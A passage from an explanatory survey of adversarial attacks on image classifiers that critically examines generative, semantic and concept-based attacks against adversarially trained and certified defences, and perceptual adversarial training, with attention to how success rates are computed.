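Song and colleagues extend the linear explanation of adversarial examples from pixels to latent codes. They consider a two-class classifier that decides by the sign of a score, and an ideal generator that always draws the requested class. If the score of a generated image is nearly linear in the code, many small changes to the code's entries add up, just as small pixel changes do. With 100 entries, weights of average magnitude 1 and a change of 0.1 per entry, the score can shift by 10, although each entry has changed by only a tenth of its usual spread.

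The argument would apply equally to an undefended network, so it does not explain why adversarial training fails to help. Adversarial training probably fails because a small step in the code can move the edge of a pen stroke. Pixels along that edge then change from black to white, far beyond the limit of 0.1 or 0.3 that the defence was built for. The premise of near-linearity is also doubtful, because the measurements contradict it for ordinary adversarial examples.

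A real generator can produce an image of the wrong class, so a disagreement between the requested class and the classifier's prediction could be the generator's error. Song and colleagues argue that the classifier is more likely to be wrong. They prove that, for a random linear function with independent and bounded weights, the bound on the average change in each output falls with fewer inputs and more outputs. A generator turns a short code into many pixel values, while a classifier turns many pixel values into a few scores, so a small change in input should affect the classifier more. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for non-linear functions. Trained networks also lack independent random weights, so the human labels are much better evidence.

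### Who decides what the picture shows

Song and colleagues showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker chose a class or clicked "N/A" if the image looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. The researchers treated the majority vote as the correct label. To check this procedure, they ran it on real MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels.

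Workers agreed less often on the generated images. All five agreed on roughly half of them, with some variation between the collections. An image could therefore count as a successful attack even if two of the five workers saw something else in it.

For the certified defences, the attack made 1,000 untargeted images of each digit against each classifier. For adversarial training, it made 100 targeted images for every pair of source and target classes. The adversarially trained MNIST network was the one Mądry and colleagues had published. Song and colleagues trained the SVHN and CelebA networks themselves, also with PGD. The table gives the results without added noise.

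| Classifier | Norm-bounded attacks: share of dataset images fooled | Generated images: share that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified, Raghunathan and colleagues | at most 35.0% (proof, ε = 0.1) | 86.6% |
| MNIST, certified, Wong and Kolter | at most 5.8% (proof, ε = 0.1) | 88.8% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 10.4% (best published attack) | 85.2% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 59.9% (PGD) | 84.2% |
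| CelebA, adversarial training | 20.5% (PGD) | 91.1% |

Noise made little difference on MNIST, where the share was 85.0%. It raised the share to 91.6% on SVHN and lowered it to 86.7% on CelebA. The SVHN network was weak to begin with, since ordinary PGD fooled it on most images.

Results for the digit 1 were much worse than the averages. People accepted only 48.3% of the images of 1s made against the classifier of Raghunathan and colleagues, and 57.3% of those made against the classifier of Wong and Kolter, but they accepted more than 80% for every other digit. So when the first classifier did not label an intended 1 as a 1, people saw a 1 less than half the time, contrary to what the argument about random linear functions would suggest.

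### What the success rates count

Song and colleagues call the figures in the last column success rates, and their table lists 88.8% beside the certified limit of 5.8%. The two percentages have different denominators, so they do not show that the attack fools the classifier fifteen times as often as the proof allows.

Wong and Kolter's certified figure of 5.82% is the share of the 10,000 MNIST test digits for which their proof failed, or 582 digits. These include the 180 that the classifier gets wrong without any attack.

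The attack was designed to return only images that the classifier misclassified, so the classifier was wrong on all 10,000. People judged that 88.8% of these images belonged to the intended class. This percentage measures how well the generator produces recognisable images of that class, so a more robust classifier would not necessarily lower it.

The measure depends little on robustness, as unaltered test images show. Wong and Kolter's classifier gets 180 test digits wrong. If people gave the official label to 162 of them, an attacker who submitted only those 180 digits, unaltered, would have a success rate of 90% by the same calculation, even though the classifier is right on 98.2% of the test set.

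The rates for targeted attacks against adversarial training (85.2%, 84.2% and 91.1%) are also shares of images that people accepted. The published procedure for the targeted attack restarts from a new random code until the classifier returns the target class, so every image that reached the workers had already fooled the network. Song and colleagues warn that the PGD figures beside these rates are not directly comparable, because PGD was untargeted and limited to small changes. The two sets of figures also have different denominators, which is another reason they are not directly comparable.

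To calculate a comparable rate, researchers would need to start from a fixed number of random codes, allow each the same number of steps, and count how many produced images that both fooled the classifier and convinced people. Song and colleagues don't report how many attempts the search discarded, so nobody can calculate this rate from their results. A defence that forced the attacker to restart a thousand times would look the same in their table as one that failed on the first attempt.

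The results still count against the defences. An automatic search produced thousands of different digits that fooled each certified classifier, and an attacker could use nearly nine in ten of them without checking them first. The number of images the search had to try doesn't matter to an attacker who needs only one.

### Did the images look real?

Ordinary PGD also defeats certified classifiers when the perturbation limit, ε, is large enough. Song and colleagues raised ε to 0.31 for Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier, where PGD succeeded on 86.0% of images, and to 0.2 for Wong and Kolter's, where it succeeded on 83.5%. They then paired each adversarial image with an unmodified MNIST image and asked workers which was the fake, so workers who could not tell would be right half the time.

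| Classifier attacked | PGD images spotted | Generated images spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated digits were harder to spot than digits with heavy PGD noise, but workers could still often identify them. Their score of 76.8% would be expected if they recognised the fake in about 54% of pairs and guessed in the rest. Song and colleagues chose PGD limits that would give success rates similar to their own, which again treats a share of attacked images as equivalent to a share of accepted ones. The comparison therefore shows which images look more natural at these settings, but not that the two attacks were equally strong.

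### Transfer to other classifiers

To measure transfer, Song and colleagues took the images made against the adversarially trained MNIST network, kept those that people had accepted, and tested other classifiers on them. These classifiers played no part in selecting the images, so the experiment has a clear denominator. The table shows how many images each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | MNIST images | Generated images | Generated images with noise |
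|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, certified | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Wong and Kolter, certified | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without noise, transfer was weak. An undefended network of the same design labelled 95.1% of the images correctly, although all of them had fooled the adversarially trained version. The images exploit errors specific to the network under attack and are evidently not hard digits in general. Finding those errors required the attacked network's gradients. The certified classifiers did worse than the undefended ones, so their training gave no protection here and may have done some harm.

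The noise column uses noise of up to 0.3 per pixel value, three times the limit that either certificate covers. Part of the fall to 63.0% may therefore come from an ordinary perturbation added to a generated digit.

### Did the attack break the certificates?

If the proof is sound, none of the generated digits can contradict a certificate. The classifier must correctly label any generated 3 that lies within the certified distance (0.1) of a certified 3 in the test set, so every generated 3 that it misclassifies must lie further than 0.1 from all the certified 3s.

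Song and colleagues accept that they did not break the original defence, because they consider a different threat model. Raghunathan and colleagues had stated their own threat model in full, and called its norm a commonly used proxy for changes that people cannot see.

But Song and colleagues argue in the introduction to the same paper that "all inputs that fool the classifier without confusing humans can pose potential security threats". This is consistent with what they say about certificates, because a guarantee can be true and still cover too little to make a system secure. Their example is an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a specially made one, in a different size or typeface. Someone who can put up a new sign has no reason to stay within 0.1 of an old photograph, so a certificate for that photograph is irrelevant.

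Whether such images are a threat in practice depends on what the attacker can do, and the experiments support only a weaker version of the claim. The attack needs the classifier's gradients, and its images transfer poorly without added noise. It also delivers a digital file straight to the classifier. An attack using a road sign would have to work at many distances and in changing light, which the experiments did not test. Taken literally, the claim also covers the ordinary mistakes that every classifier makes on legible test images. The generative attack differs in that it can produce new errors on demand, and its targeted version lets the attacker choose both the true class and the wrong answer.

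The images do refute some broader hopes. Raghunathan and colleagues presented certificates as a way to end the arms race between attacks and defences, but certificates can end it only within a stated class of attacks. Wong and Kolter write in their abstract that their method is guaranteed to detect all adversarial examples among previously unseen inputs, but their formal result covers only small perturbations of images that the classifier gets right.

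Song and colleagues do not report how many of their generated images would have passed the detection method, which flags any input that cannot receive a certificate. A generated 3 that lies deep inside the region the classifier labels 5 would receive a certificate for the label 5 and pass, but one near a boundary would be flagged. Their results therefore leave open whether this part of the defence would have worked.

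### Meaningful changes to existing images

Other researchers in the same years modified existing images in ways that people tend to ignore. Their success rates are easier to interpret because they are percentages of the images attacked.

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) made the simplest choice and altered only colour. They shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph by the same amounts and left the brightness component alone. The attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 1,000 random shifts per image, starting with hue only and gradually allowing larger changes to saturation. It reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues from 87.3% to 8.4%, slightly above the 5.7% of an undefended network under the same attack. Hosseini and Poovendran relied on psychological evidence that people classify objects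 by shape more than by colour, and did not ask people to label the altered images.

Adversarial training made an MNIST classifier much more vulnerable to rotation and translation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), the attacker may rotate a digit by up to 30 degrees and move it by up to three pixels in each direction. Trying all 775 combinations on a grid reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.31% to 26.02%, and an adversarially trained network's from 98.65% to 1.20%. On CIFAR-10 the defence helped slightly, leaving 6.02% accuracy compared with 2.80% for the ordinary network.

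Engstrom and colleagues also found that gradients were a poor way to find the worst rotation. A gradient-based search left the adversarially trained MNIST network with 81.23% accuracy, while the grid search reduced it to 1.20%. As the angle changes, the loss has many small peaks and flat stretches where the gradient-based search gets stuck. A tester who relied on gradients, as is usual for norm-bounded attacks, would have judged the network fairly robust.

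Latent codes can also guide changes to an existing picture. In *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) encoded each image as a point on a learned manifold, a lower-dimensional surface near which realistic images lie. They moved the point slightly along that surface and decoded it into a new image. They report that this fooled an adversarially trained network on 97.2% of MNIST images when the change to the image was limited to 0.3.

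Dia and colleagues' result of 97.6% against Wong and Kolter's certified classifier is much less informative, because it used an L-infinity limit of about 1.2, twelve times the certified one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that limit permits any image. Dia and colleagues say that their rates are not directly comparable with those of Song and colleagues, which are based on workers' votes. For their own images, they asked ten people about 50 digits, and all of them judged every digit sound.

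Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, made meaningful changes to ImageNet photographs. One of their attacks uses a network that adds natural colours to black-and-white pictures, guided by hints about the colour at certain points. The attacker adjusts the hints until the classifier returns a chosen wrong class. To keep the picture plausible, the attack starts with true colours in areas where only one colour would look right, such as a grey road, and leaves more freedom for objects such as umbrellas. With white-box access to an undefended network, the attack reached the target class on more than 99% of images from ten classes. When people saw a recoloured photograph next to the original for three seconds, they picked the recoloured one as real 47.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

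There is less evidence about defended classifiers. Bhattad and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network only on images made to fool a different, undefended network, and it misclassified 12.5% of them. An undefended network of the same type misclassified 14.1%, so adversarial training gave little extra protection against these transferred images, but the test doesn't show how the adversarially trained network would perform under a white-box attack. The images were recoloured versions of existing photographs. Generating new ones at this scale was still impractical at the time because GANs were unstable and expensive to train on collections as varied as ImageNet, which had limited fully generated attacks to digits and faces.

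## What is a concept-based attack, and what has it shown about defended classifiers?

Diffusion models can generate convincing pictures of most everyday objects. Fine-tuning such a model, which means briefly training it further on a handful of photographs, also lets it depict one particular object, such as a specific corgi, in new settings like a beach or snow. Zhang and colleagues presented a concept-based attack at ICLR in 2026 that uses this ability to generate new pictures of one object, which a classifier then assigns to a wrong class chosen by the attacker.

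### Two attacks with one name

Four years earlier, Schneider and Apruzzese (2022) had used the name for a different attack in *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker starts with an original picture and a picture of the class that the classifier should be made to return. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures into short codes and rebuild them, encodes both. The attacker moves from the original's code towards the other one, as far as a limit on the L2 distance from the original picture allows, and decodes the result. People may well notice the change. Schneider and Apruzzese have in mind a seller who wants a flattering photograph to sway both an automatic price estimate and potential buyers.

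Of the versions of Schneider and Apruzzese's attack that work with codes, the most effective reduced an undefended network's accuracy on MNIST to 21%. The same images reduced the accuracy of two other undefended networks, which were not used to make them, to 20%. Such complete transfer is suspicious, and the pictures suggest that the attack may have turned some digits into other digits. Schneider and Apruzzese remark that some of their altered 9s are easy to mistake for a 1, and that other results look like forged members of the target class. If people would now call the digit a 1, the classifier is right to do the same. Nobody labelled the images, so the proportion changed in this way is unknown. The experiments included no defended classifier, so they provide no evidence about the defences.

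(*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023) concerns yet another matter, attacks on tools that explain a classifier's decisions in terms of concepts.)

For Zhang and colleagues, a concept is a probability distribution over pictures of the same thing, which can be a whole class, such as corgis, or one individual. Song and colleagues' generated digits were a class-wide attack, since any legible 3 would do. An attack on an individual has to keep that individual recognisable, but may change its pose, the viewpoint and the surroundings. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone selling a protected animal online, who must show buyers that particular animal while getting the picture past the site's filter. The seller doesn't care about the background and has no original photograph that the picture must resemble closely.

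### Adversarial images as samples from a product

The attack rests on a way of describing adversarial examples that Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, worked out for single images. They begin with the kind of sum that Szegedy and colleagues had minimised in 2013:

D(x₀, x) + c · f(x, t)

x₀ is the original image, t is the target class, and D is a measure of distance. f is the classifier's loss for the target class, −log p(t | x). The constant c sets how much fooling the classifier matters compared with staying close to x₀.

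Suppose the attacker follows the gradient of this sum downhill but adds a little random noise at every step, a procedure called Langevin dynamics. The search then never settles on one image. In the long run it visits each image x with a probability proportional to exp(−D(x₀, x) − c · f(x, t)). The exponential of a sum is a product, so

p_adv(x) ∝ p_dis(x) · p_vic(x)

with p_dis(x) ∝ exp(−D(x₀, x)) and p_vic(x) ∝ exp(−c · f(x, t)), where ∝ means "is proportional to". Zhang, Zhang and Wischik call p_dis the distance distribution and p_vic the victim distribution, after the classifier under attack. With this choice of f, p_vic is proportional to the target class's probability raised to the power c. For c = 2, an image to which the classifier gives an 80% chance of being the target counts 64 times as much as one that gets 10%. An image is a likely sample from the product only if it scores well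 on both factors.

If D is the squared L2 norm, the distance distribution is a Gaussian centred at x₀. This is a soft version of the usual hard limit of ε, which corresponds to a distribution that gives equal probability to every image within ε of x₀ and none to the rest.

The distance distribution in the formula doesn't have to come from a norm, so Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replaced the Gaussian with a generative model of the single image being attacked. For an MNIST digit, they trained the model on shifted, rotated and gently distorted copies of that digit. For a photograph, they fine-tuned a diffusion model on it. Whoever builds such a model decides which changes preserve the image's meaning, whereas previously the choice of norm determined this by default. Zhang and colleagues then fitted the model to many pictures of the same object. With only one picture, this method is the same as the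 earlier attack, which makes the single-picture case a natural control for their experiments.

The account also gives a reason why adversarial training helps against small changes. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik drew samples from the victim distribution alone, without an original image. The samples were vague shapes for an ordinary MNIST network but legible digits of the target class for an adversarially trained one. Such a network gives a high probability to "1" mostly when the picture looks like a 1. A Gaussian around a picture of a 7 hardly overlaps with such pictures, and the samples that do fool the network tend to show traces of a 1. By this reasoning, a robust classifier should force the attacker either to fail or to draw the target class. Widening the distance distribution is meant to avoid this.

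### What the theorem covers and what the experiment measures

A one-dimensional example shows how widening the distribution can help an attacker. Suppose a single number describes an image, the original is at 0, and the classifier errs whenever the number exceeds 3. A normal distribution centred on 0 puts 0.13% of its mass beyond 3 if its standard deviation is 1, and 15.9% if its standard deviation is 3. An attacker who blindly draws ten samples therefore has a 1.3% chance of finding at least one error with the narrow distribution and an 82% chance with the wide one.

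This is only useful if the pictures beyond the boundary still show the corgi. Widening a Gaussian over pixels adds noise until the picture is unrecognisable. Widening a model of the corgi varies the pose and background instead, and if the model is good, even its distant samples still show the corgi.

Zhang and colleagues state the benefit of widening in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples x from p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as q becomes a worse stand-in for p. Their Theorem 1 concerns distributions of the form

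q(x) = exp(−β · D(x, μ)) / Z(β)

where μ is the centre of the concept and Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β makes q wider. The theorem states that, for any p, KL(p‖q) increases with β whenever

E_p[D(x, μ)] > E_q[D(x, μ)]

E is the average under each distribution, so the condition is that samples from p lie further from the centre, on average, than samples from q. The proof takes one derivative, because the slope of KL(p‖q) with respect to β equals the left side of the condition minus the right. If p is the victim distribution and q is the distance distribution, widening q brings it closer to p as long as the condition holds.

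Zhang and colleagues argue that the condition always holds in their setting, because if a distance distribution's own samples lay further out than the victim's, it would not be concentrated on the original concept. This is a reasonable assumption about where the attacker starts, but every widening also raises the right-hand side of the condition, which limits how far widening can go before it stops helping.

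Their experiment estimates the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(distance‖victim). For each object, they fitted one diffusion model to all its pictures and another to a single picture, then estimated how much closer the first was to the victim distribution. Averaged over 30 target classes, the model of the whole concept was closer for all 26 objects. For four of them, the reported spread across target classes is larger than the average, which suggests that the single-picture model was closer for some target classes. The estimate also includes a correction that assumes both models share the same fine detail unrelated to meaning, which Zhang and colleagues concede may not hold exactly.

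The direction of the KL divergence matters because widening the distance distribution can lower one divergence while raising the other. Suppose D is the squared distance, the victim distribution is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the distance distribution is normal with mean 0. Widening the distance distribution from a standard deviation of 1 to 3 lowers KL(victim‖distance) from 4.50 to 1.15, as the theorem requires, but raises KL(distance‖victim) from 4.50 to 7.40. The wider distribution places much of its mass around −3, where the victim distribution has almost none, and only the second divergence penalises that heavily. The theorem therefore does not predict the experimental result and is not confirmed by it. The two fitted models also differ in more than β, whereas the theorem varies only β.

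Neither divergence tells us how often a sample fools the classifier while still showing the right corgi. For that, someone has to count images.

### Results with full access to the classifier

Zhang and colleagues used 26 objects, including dogs, soft toys, sneakers and a teapot. They had a few photographs of each object and used a text-to-image model to generate 30 more of each in new poses and places. They chose 30 target classes at random from ImageNet's 1,000, including goldfish, ambulance and pizza. Pairing every object with every target gave 780 attacks per method, so these results have a fixed denominator, which Song and colleagues' results lacked.

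Each concept-based attack generated ten candidates and kept the one for which the classifier ranked the target class highest. When candidates tied on rank, a conservative rule kept the one with the lowest target-class probability, to stay close to the original concept, and an aggressive rule kept the one with the highest. The choice of rule does not affect white-box success, which required the classifier to rank the target class first.

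The table compares the attack with its single-image version and three attacks by other researchers. NCF changes an image's colours. ACA and DiffAttack adjust one photograph by using the classifier's gradient to change the photograph's codes in a diffusion model. The last column gives the share of images that people judged to show the same item as the original, and covers only images made against the standard ResNet-50, a widely used photograph classifier.

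| Attack | Success, standard ResNet-50 | Success, "ResNet-50 Adv" | Same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 1.2% | 0.9% | 18.6% |
| ACA | 6.0% | 5.1% | 28.1% |
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 81.8% | 75.8% |
| Single-image version | 59.2% | 61.3% | 80.4% |
| Concept-based attack | 97.8% | 94.2% | 96.5% (conservative), 88.1% (aggressive) |

The attack succeeded against the standard network. With the conservative rule, 763 of the 780 images fooled the classifier and people accepted 753, so at least 736 (94%) met both conditions. Ordinary classification errors cannot explain many of these successes, because a classifier hardly ever mistakes an unaltered corgi for an ambulance. A few pairs were easier, such as a toy car with the target "sports car" or one of the seven dogs with one of the four target dog breeds, but these make up less than 4% of the total.

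Drawing ten candidates per attack raised the success rate, but using a concept model raised it more. With one candidate, the single-image version succeeded 26.0% of the time and the concept-based attack 81.4%. If all 780 pairs had been equally hard, ten tries at 26% would have succeeded in about 95% of cases, but the single-image version reached only 59.2% with ten candidates. It evidently failed on almost every try for some pairs, and the wider concept model let the attack succeed on most of those.

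The lead over DiffAttack is less secure. DiffAttack produced one image per pair, and its 84.2% is slightly better than the concept-based attack's 81.4% with one candidate. It is also much faster, taking 12 seconds per image compared with 75 seconds plus about eight hours of fine-tuning per object. Its images look worse, though. Zhang and colleagues show a chow chow that lost its fur detail and front legs. Against a vision transformer, a different type of network, the gap between the two attacks was smaller, at 85.5% versus 81.4%, even with ten candidates. Zhang and colleagues ran the rival attacks themselves, mostly at default settings, so ACA's 6.0% may reflect those settings as much as the method.

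### Were these systems "previously considered robust"?

Zhang and colleagues write that their work exposes critical weaknesses "in systems previously considered robust". Of the four defended classifiers in their paper, they attacked only ResNet-50 Adv with full access. They attacked the other three, Inception V3 Adv, EfficientNet B7 Adv and Ensemble IncRes V2, only with transferred images. The designers of those three never claimed white-box robustness to strong attacks.

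The result for ResNet-50 Adv matters because it bears on two possible explanations for the attack's success. The attack may find poses and backgrounds that confuse the network, as Zhang and colleagues believe. Or it may generate an ordinary new picture of the corgi and hide a small pixel-level perturbation in it, which would make it a form of an existing attack.

There is some reason to suspect that the concept-based attack's images contain hidden perturbations, because it steers its diffusion model in a similar way to AdvDiff, an earlier attack that adds the classifier's gradient to each step in which the diffusion model removes noise. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) show a case in which AdvDiff's images with and without this steering hardly differ, so the steering amounts to a norm-bounded perturbation. They suggest that the diffusion model keeps the picture realistic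 while the classifier's gradient pushes it to the nearest point that gets the target label, and for an ordinary classifier such points lie imperceptibly close to realistic images. One could test the concept-based attack for this by generating each picture twice from the same random numbers, with and without the steering, and measuring the difference, but Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison.

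A network that resists small perturbations would block much of that route. If ResNet-50 Adv is such a network, the attack's 94.2% success rate is good evidence that it exploits larger, meaningful changes, and that adversarial training gives little protection from them. But Zhang and colleagues do not describe how the network was trained, including which attack produced the training examples and what norm and perturbation limit were used. Training on one-step examples would have left the network vulnerable to ordinary multi-step attacks.

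The single-image version's success rate was two points higher against ResNet-50 Adv than against the standard network, which suggests weak training. Under the product account, success should have fallen, because a robust network's victim distribution should overlap less with the neighbourhood of one photograph. But the difference is too small to be conclusive, and an attack that relied on large changes from the start might show the same pattern.

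Even if the network was properly trained against PGD, the result would not contradict a claim of norm-bounded robustness, because such a claim covers only small changes to an existing image, and these images are new. Zhang and colleagues did not test any certified classifiers or purification defences, and their user study did not cover the images made against ResNet-50 Adv. Automatic image-quality scores were only slightly lower for those images, but those scores don't establish that people still see the same corgi.

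### What transfer says about the other defences

The images from the standard ResNet-50 almost never made the other defended classifiers return the target class. The table compares the single-image attack with the concept-based attack under the aggressive rule, which transferred better. The last column comes from Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, who had tested the single-image attack on the same three classifiers but counted any wrong label as a success. Its ranges cover three settings of the weight c.

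| Defended classifier | Concept-based, target first | Concept-based, target in top five | Single-image, target first | Single-image, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 Adv | 1.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 43.4–51.4% |
| EfficientNet B7 Adv | 1.4% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 37.7–44.2% |
| Ensemble IncRes V2 | 1.3% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 39.7–46.5% |

The highest "target first" rate, 1.4%, is 11 of 780 images. Under the conservative rule, at most two images transferred to any of these classifiers. Zhang and colleagues put the top-five figures in their main table because the target rarely came first with any method, but a classifier can rank "ambulance" fifth and still identify the dog correctly.

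These numbers are not evidence that the defences helped either, because transfer to undefended networks was just as rare, between 1.2% and 2.8%. The defended EfficientNet B7 did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

Even where the targeted success rate was low, the defended classifiers may have mislabelled the images, giving a label that was neither the correct one nor the attacker's target. Any harmless label would be enough for someone selling a protected animal. The experiments with the concept-based attack do not include the rate of untargeted errors when the attacker cannot see the classifier's gradients, which is the rate that matters to this seller.

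The last column of the table suggests that this rate could be high, with some caveats. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs and do not report how many of the unaltered ones each classifier got wrong. ImageNet has many similar classes, which classifiers often confuse without any attack, so an unknown part of the 40 to 50% was there beforehand. They also showed people each altered photograph beside its original and asked which one a computer had modified. People chose wrongly in 25% to 31% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, so the changes were often noticeable. But they did not ask people to label the altered photographs, so the test does not show whether the object had stayed the same.

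The evidence is firmer for digits. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik attacked an adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues' design with 1,800 targeted images, and people gave 92.6% of them the original label. The reported white-box success of 100% means little, because the procedure discarded every image that failed. But the transfer tests used classifiers that had no part in this selection:

| Classifier | PGD images | Images from the generative model |
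|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 10.2% | 24.3% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 7.2% | 18.5% |
| Wong and Kolter, certified | 10.7% | 39.2% |

They tuned both attacks so that people would recognise about 90% of the digits. The generative attack then succeeded between two and four times as often as the other, and the certified classifier fared worst. Song and colleagues had also found the certified classifiers weaker than ordinary networks on transferred digits. The certificates remain valid because they do not cover such digits. The figures show that a generative attack can transfer from one classifier with well-supported norm-bounded robustness to another, at least for handwritten digits.

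### Why images that transfer tend to show the target class

The product account could explain why attacks transfer poorly between photograph classifiers. Each classifier has its own victim distribution. The attack samples from the region where the distance distribution overlaps with the victim distribution of the classifier under attack, and another classifier may give that region almost no probability. Zhang and colleagues point out that the victim distributions of two good classifiers must overlap on pictures that really show the target class. An attacker who wants transfer above all will therefore tend to move towards such pictures.

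Some of the results fit this explanation. Schneider and Apruzzese's forged digits transferred almost perfectly. In the concept-based attack, the aggressive rule raised transfer to the defended classifiers from at most 0.3% to between 1.0% and 1.4%, while the share of pictures that people accepted as the same item fell from 96.5% to 88.1%.

Collins and colleagues deliberately build on the same tendency. They want to imitate natural adversarial examples, which are ordinary, unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. Such photographs often fool several networks, probably because networks learn the same shortcuts from similar data. For example, a network that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail to recognise a shark lying on sand.

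NatADiff steers a diffusion model towards images that belong to both the true class and the wrong one. It also averages the classifier's gradient over several transformed copies of the image. Small perturbations tend to stop working after a crop or a rotation, so averaging largely cancels their contribution and leaves visible features of the wrong class. Collins and colleagues report that NatADiff's white-box success is comparable to that of earlier attacks, that its images transfer significantly better to other classifiers, and that they resemble natural errors more closely than AdvDiff's do.

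How much this counts against a classifier depends on which features the attack adds to the picture. If added sand makes the network mislabel a shark, the network is wrong, because everyone can still see a shark. If the attack adds an ambulance behind the corgi, "ambulance" is a fair answer from a program that can return only one label. Zhang and colleagues object that work on unrestricted attacks counts a picture as a success even when it contains an object of the target class. But their own user study would not have caught such cases, because participants judged whether two pictures showed the same item and were told to ignore added accessories. Asking participants to name everything they saw would have distinguished pictures that contain an object of the target class from those that don't.

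Zhang and colleagues also claim that very high transfer is impossible without changing the identity of the original object. They support this with a diagram of overlapping distributions but do not prove it, and natural errors are evidence against it. The shark on the sand keeps its identity, yet several networks may misclassify it because they rely on the same cue. A concept model that varies the background already produces such images, so the attack's low transfer rate so far may be due more to its search method than to a fixed limit.

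## Can a classifier be trained to withstand changes that keep an image's meaning?

Adversarial training against small pixel changes gives a classifier no practice on the new poses and backgrounds of a concept-based attack, so an obvious remedy is to keep the training method and replace the changes. In the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, a set M(x) of images with the same meaning as x takes the place of the images within ε of x:

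min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in M(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The training label y still comes from the original image, so if M(x) contains images that people would label differently, the classifier learns wrong labels. It also never trains on any changes attackers use that M(x) leaves out. The trainer also needs a search that finds the worst members of M(x). Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search missed most of the harmful rotations, and a classifier trained with a search like that could look robust when it isn't.

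Only people can say which images belong in M(x), and researchers can't ask them at every training step. Researchers have therefore tried substitutes, mainly a learned measure of how different two images look and generative models that produce the altered images.

### Limiting how different an image looks

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define M(x) as the set of all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of x. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network. Activations are the numbers that the network's inner layers output, and each layer produces a list of them for every position in the image.

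1. Pass the image through the network and record the list of activations at every position in every layer.
2. Scale each list so that its L2 norm is 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join everything into one long vector, φ(x).

The distance is d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues tested with a limit of 0.5, so the squared distance can be at most 0.25. If a network has five layers and the squared distance is split evenly among them, each layer's activation vector can rotate by about 13 degrees.

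Finding the worst image within this limit is harder than with a pixel norm, because a neural network defines the boundary. The strongest attack in the paper, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), looks for the image x′ that maximises

margin(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The margin is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The full attack tries different values of λ until it finds an image within the limit that the classifier gets wrong.

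Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a version of this attack that needs less computation because it doesn't search over λ. For each batch of images, PAT runs the attack, then updates the classifier to lower its loss on the resulting images with their original labels. Some of these images end up slightly outside the limit, which matters little in training but would invalidate a test. Either a separate AlexNet or the classifier itself can measure the distance. If the classifier is used, the distance measure changes during training.

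To check that LPIPS tracks human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a photograph and an altered copy and asked whether the two were the same. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank between them. The workers gave 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated strongly with the share of pairs that people called different (r = 0.94, using AlexNet).

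An earlier behavioural study had found that distances between a deep network's internal representations did not match human perception. The studies may disagree partly because of the averaging, since a measure can rank whole attacks correctly and still misjudge individual pairs. Laidlaw and colleagues also asked only whether people noticed a change, so their study supports LPIPS as a measure of visibility, not of whether an image still shows the same thing.

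### Results on attacks that training never used

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against five kinds of attack not used in its training. The attacks change pixels within an L-infinity or L2 limit, alter the image's JPEG-compressed form, shift small regions, or recolour the image. The "all five" column counts only images that the classifier gets right under every attack.

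| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, self-measured | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

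A classifier trained only on L-infinity changes loses most of its accuracy when the attacker can choose among the five kinds of change. A classifier trained with PAT still classifies nearly a third of the images correctly, but the training lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs by more than sixteen points.

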